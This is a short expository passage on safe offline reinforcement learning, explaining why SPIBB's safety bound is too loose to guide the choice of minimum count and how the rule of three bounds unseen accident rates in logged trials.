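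These results are much better than the theory guarantees. The grid experiments used minimum counts as low as 5 to 20. At a count of 20, the error term in SPIBB's safety theorem is over 100 in a problem where no return exceeds 1, so the theorem doesn't rule out any loss in performance. Choosing the count therefore depends on experience with similar problems. If it is too low, the new policy may rely on records of lucky outcomes, and if it is too high, the old policy hardly changes.

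Records can also miss rare accidents. If 3,000 recorded trials contain no accident, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about one in 1,000 on the old policy's accident rate. A new policy that combines familiar actions in a different way may have a higher rate, and the people present when it runs will be exposed to that risk before anyone has measured it.
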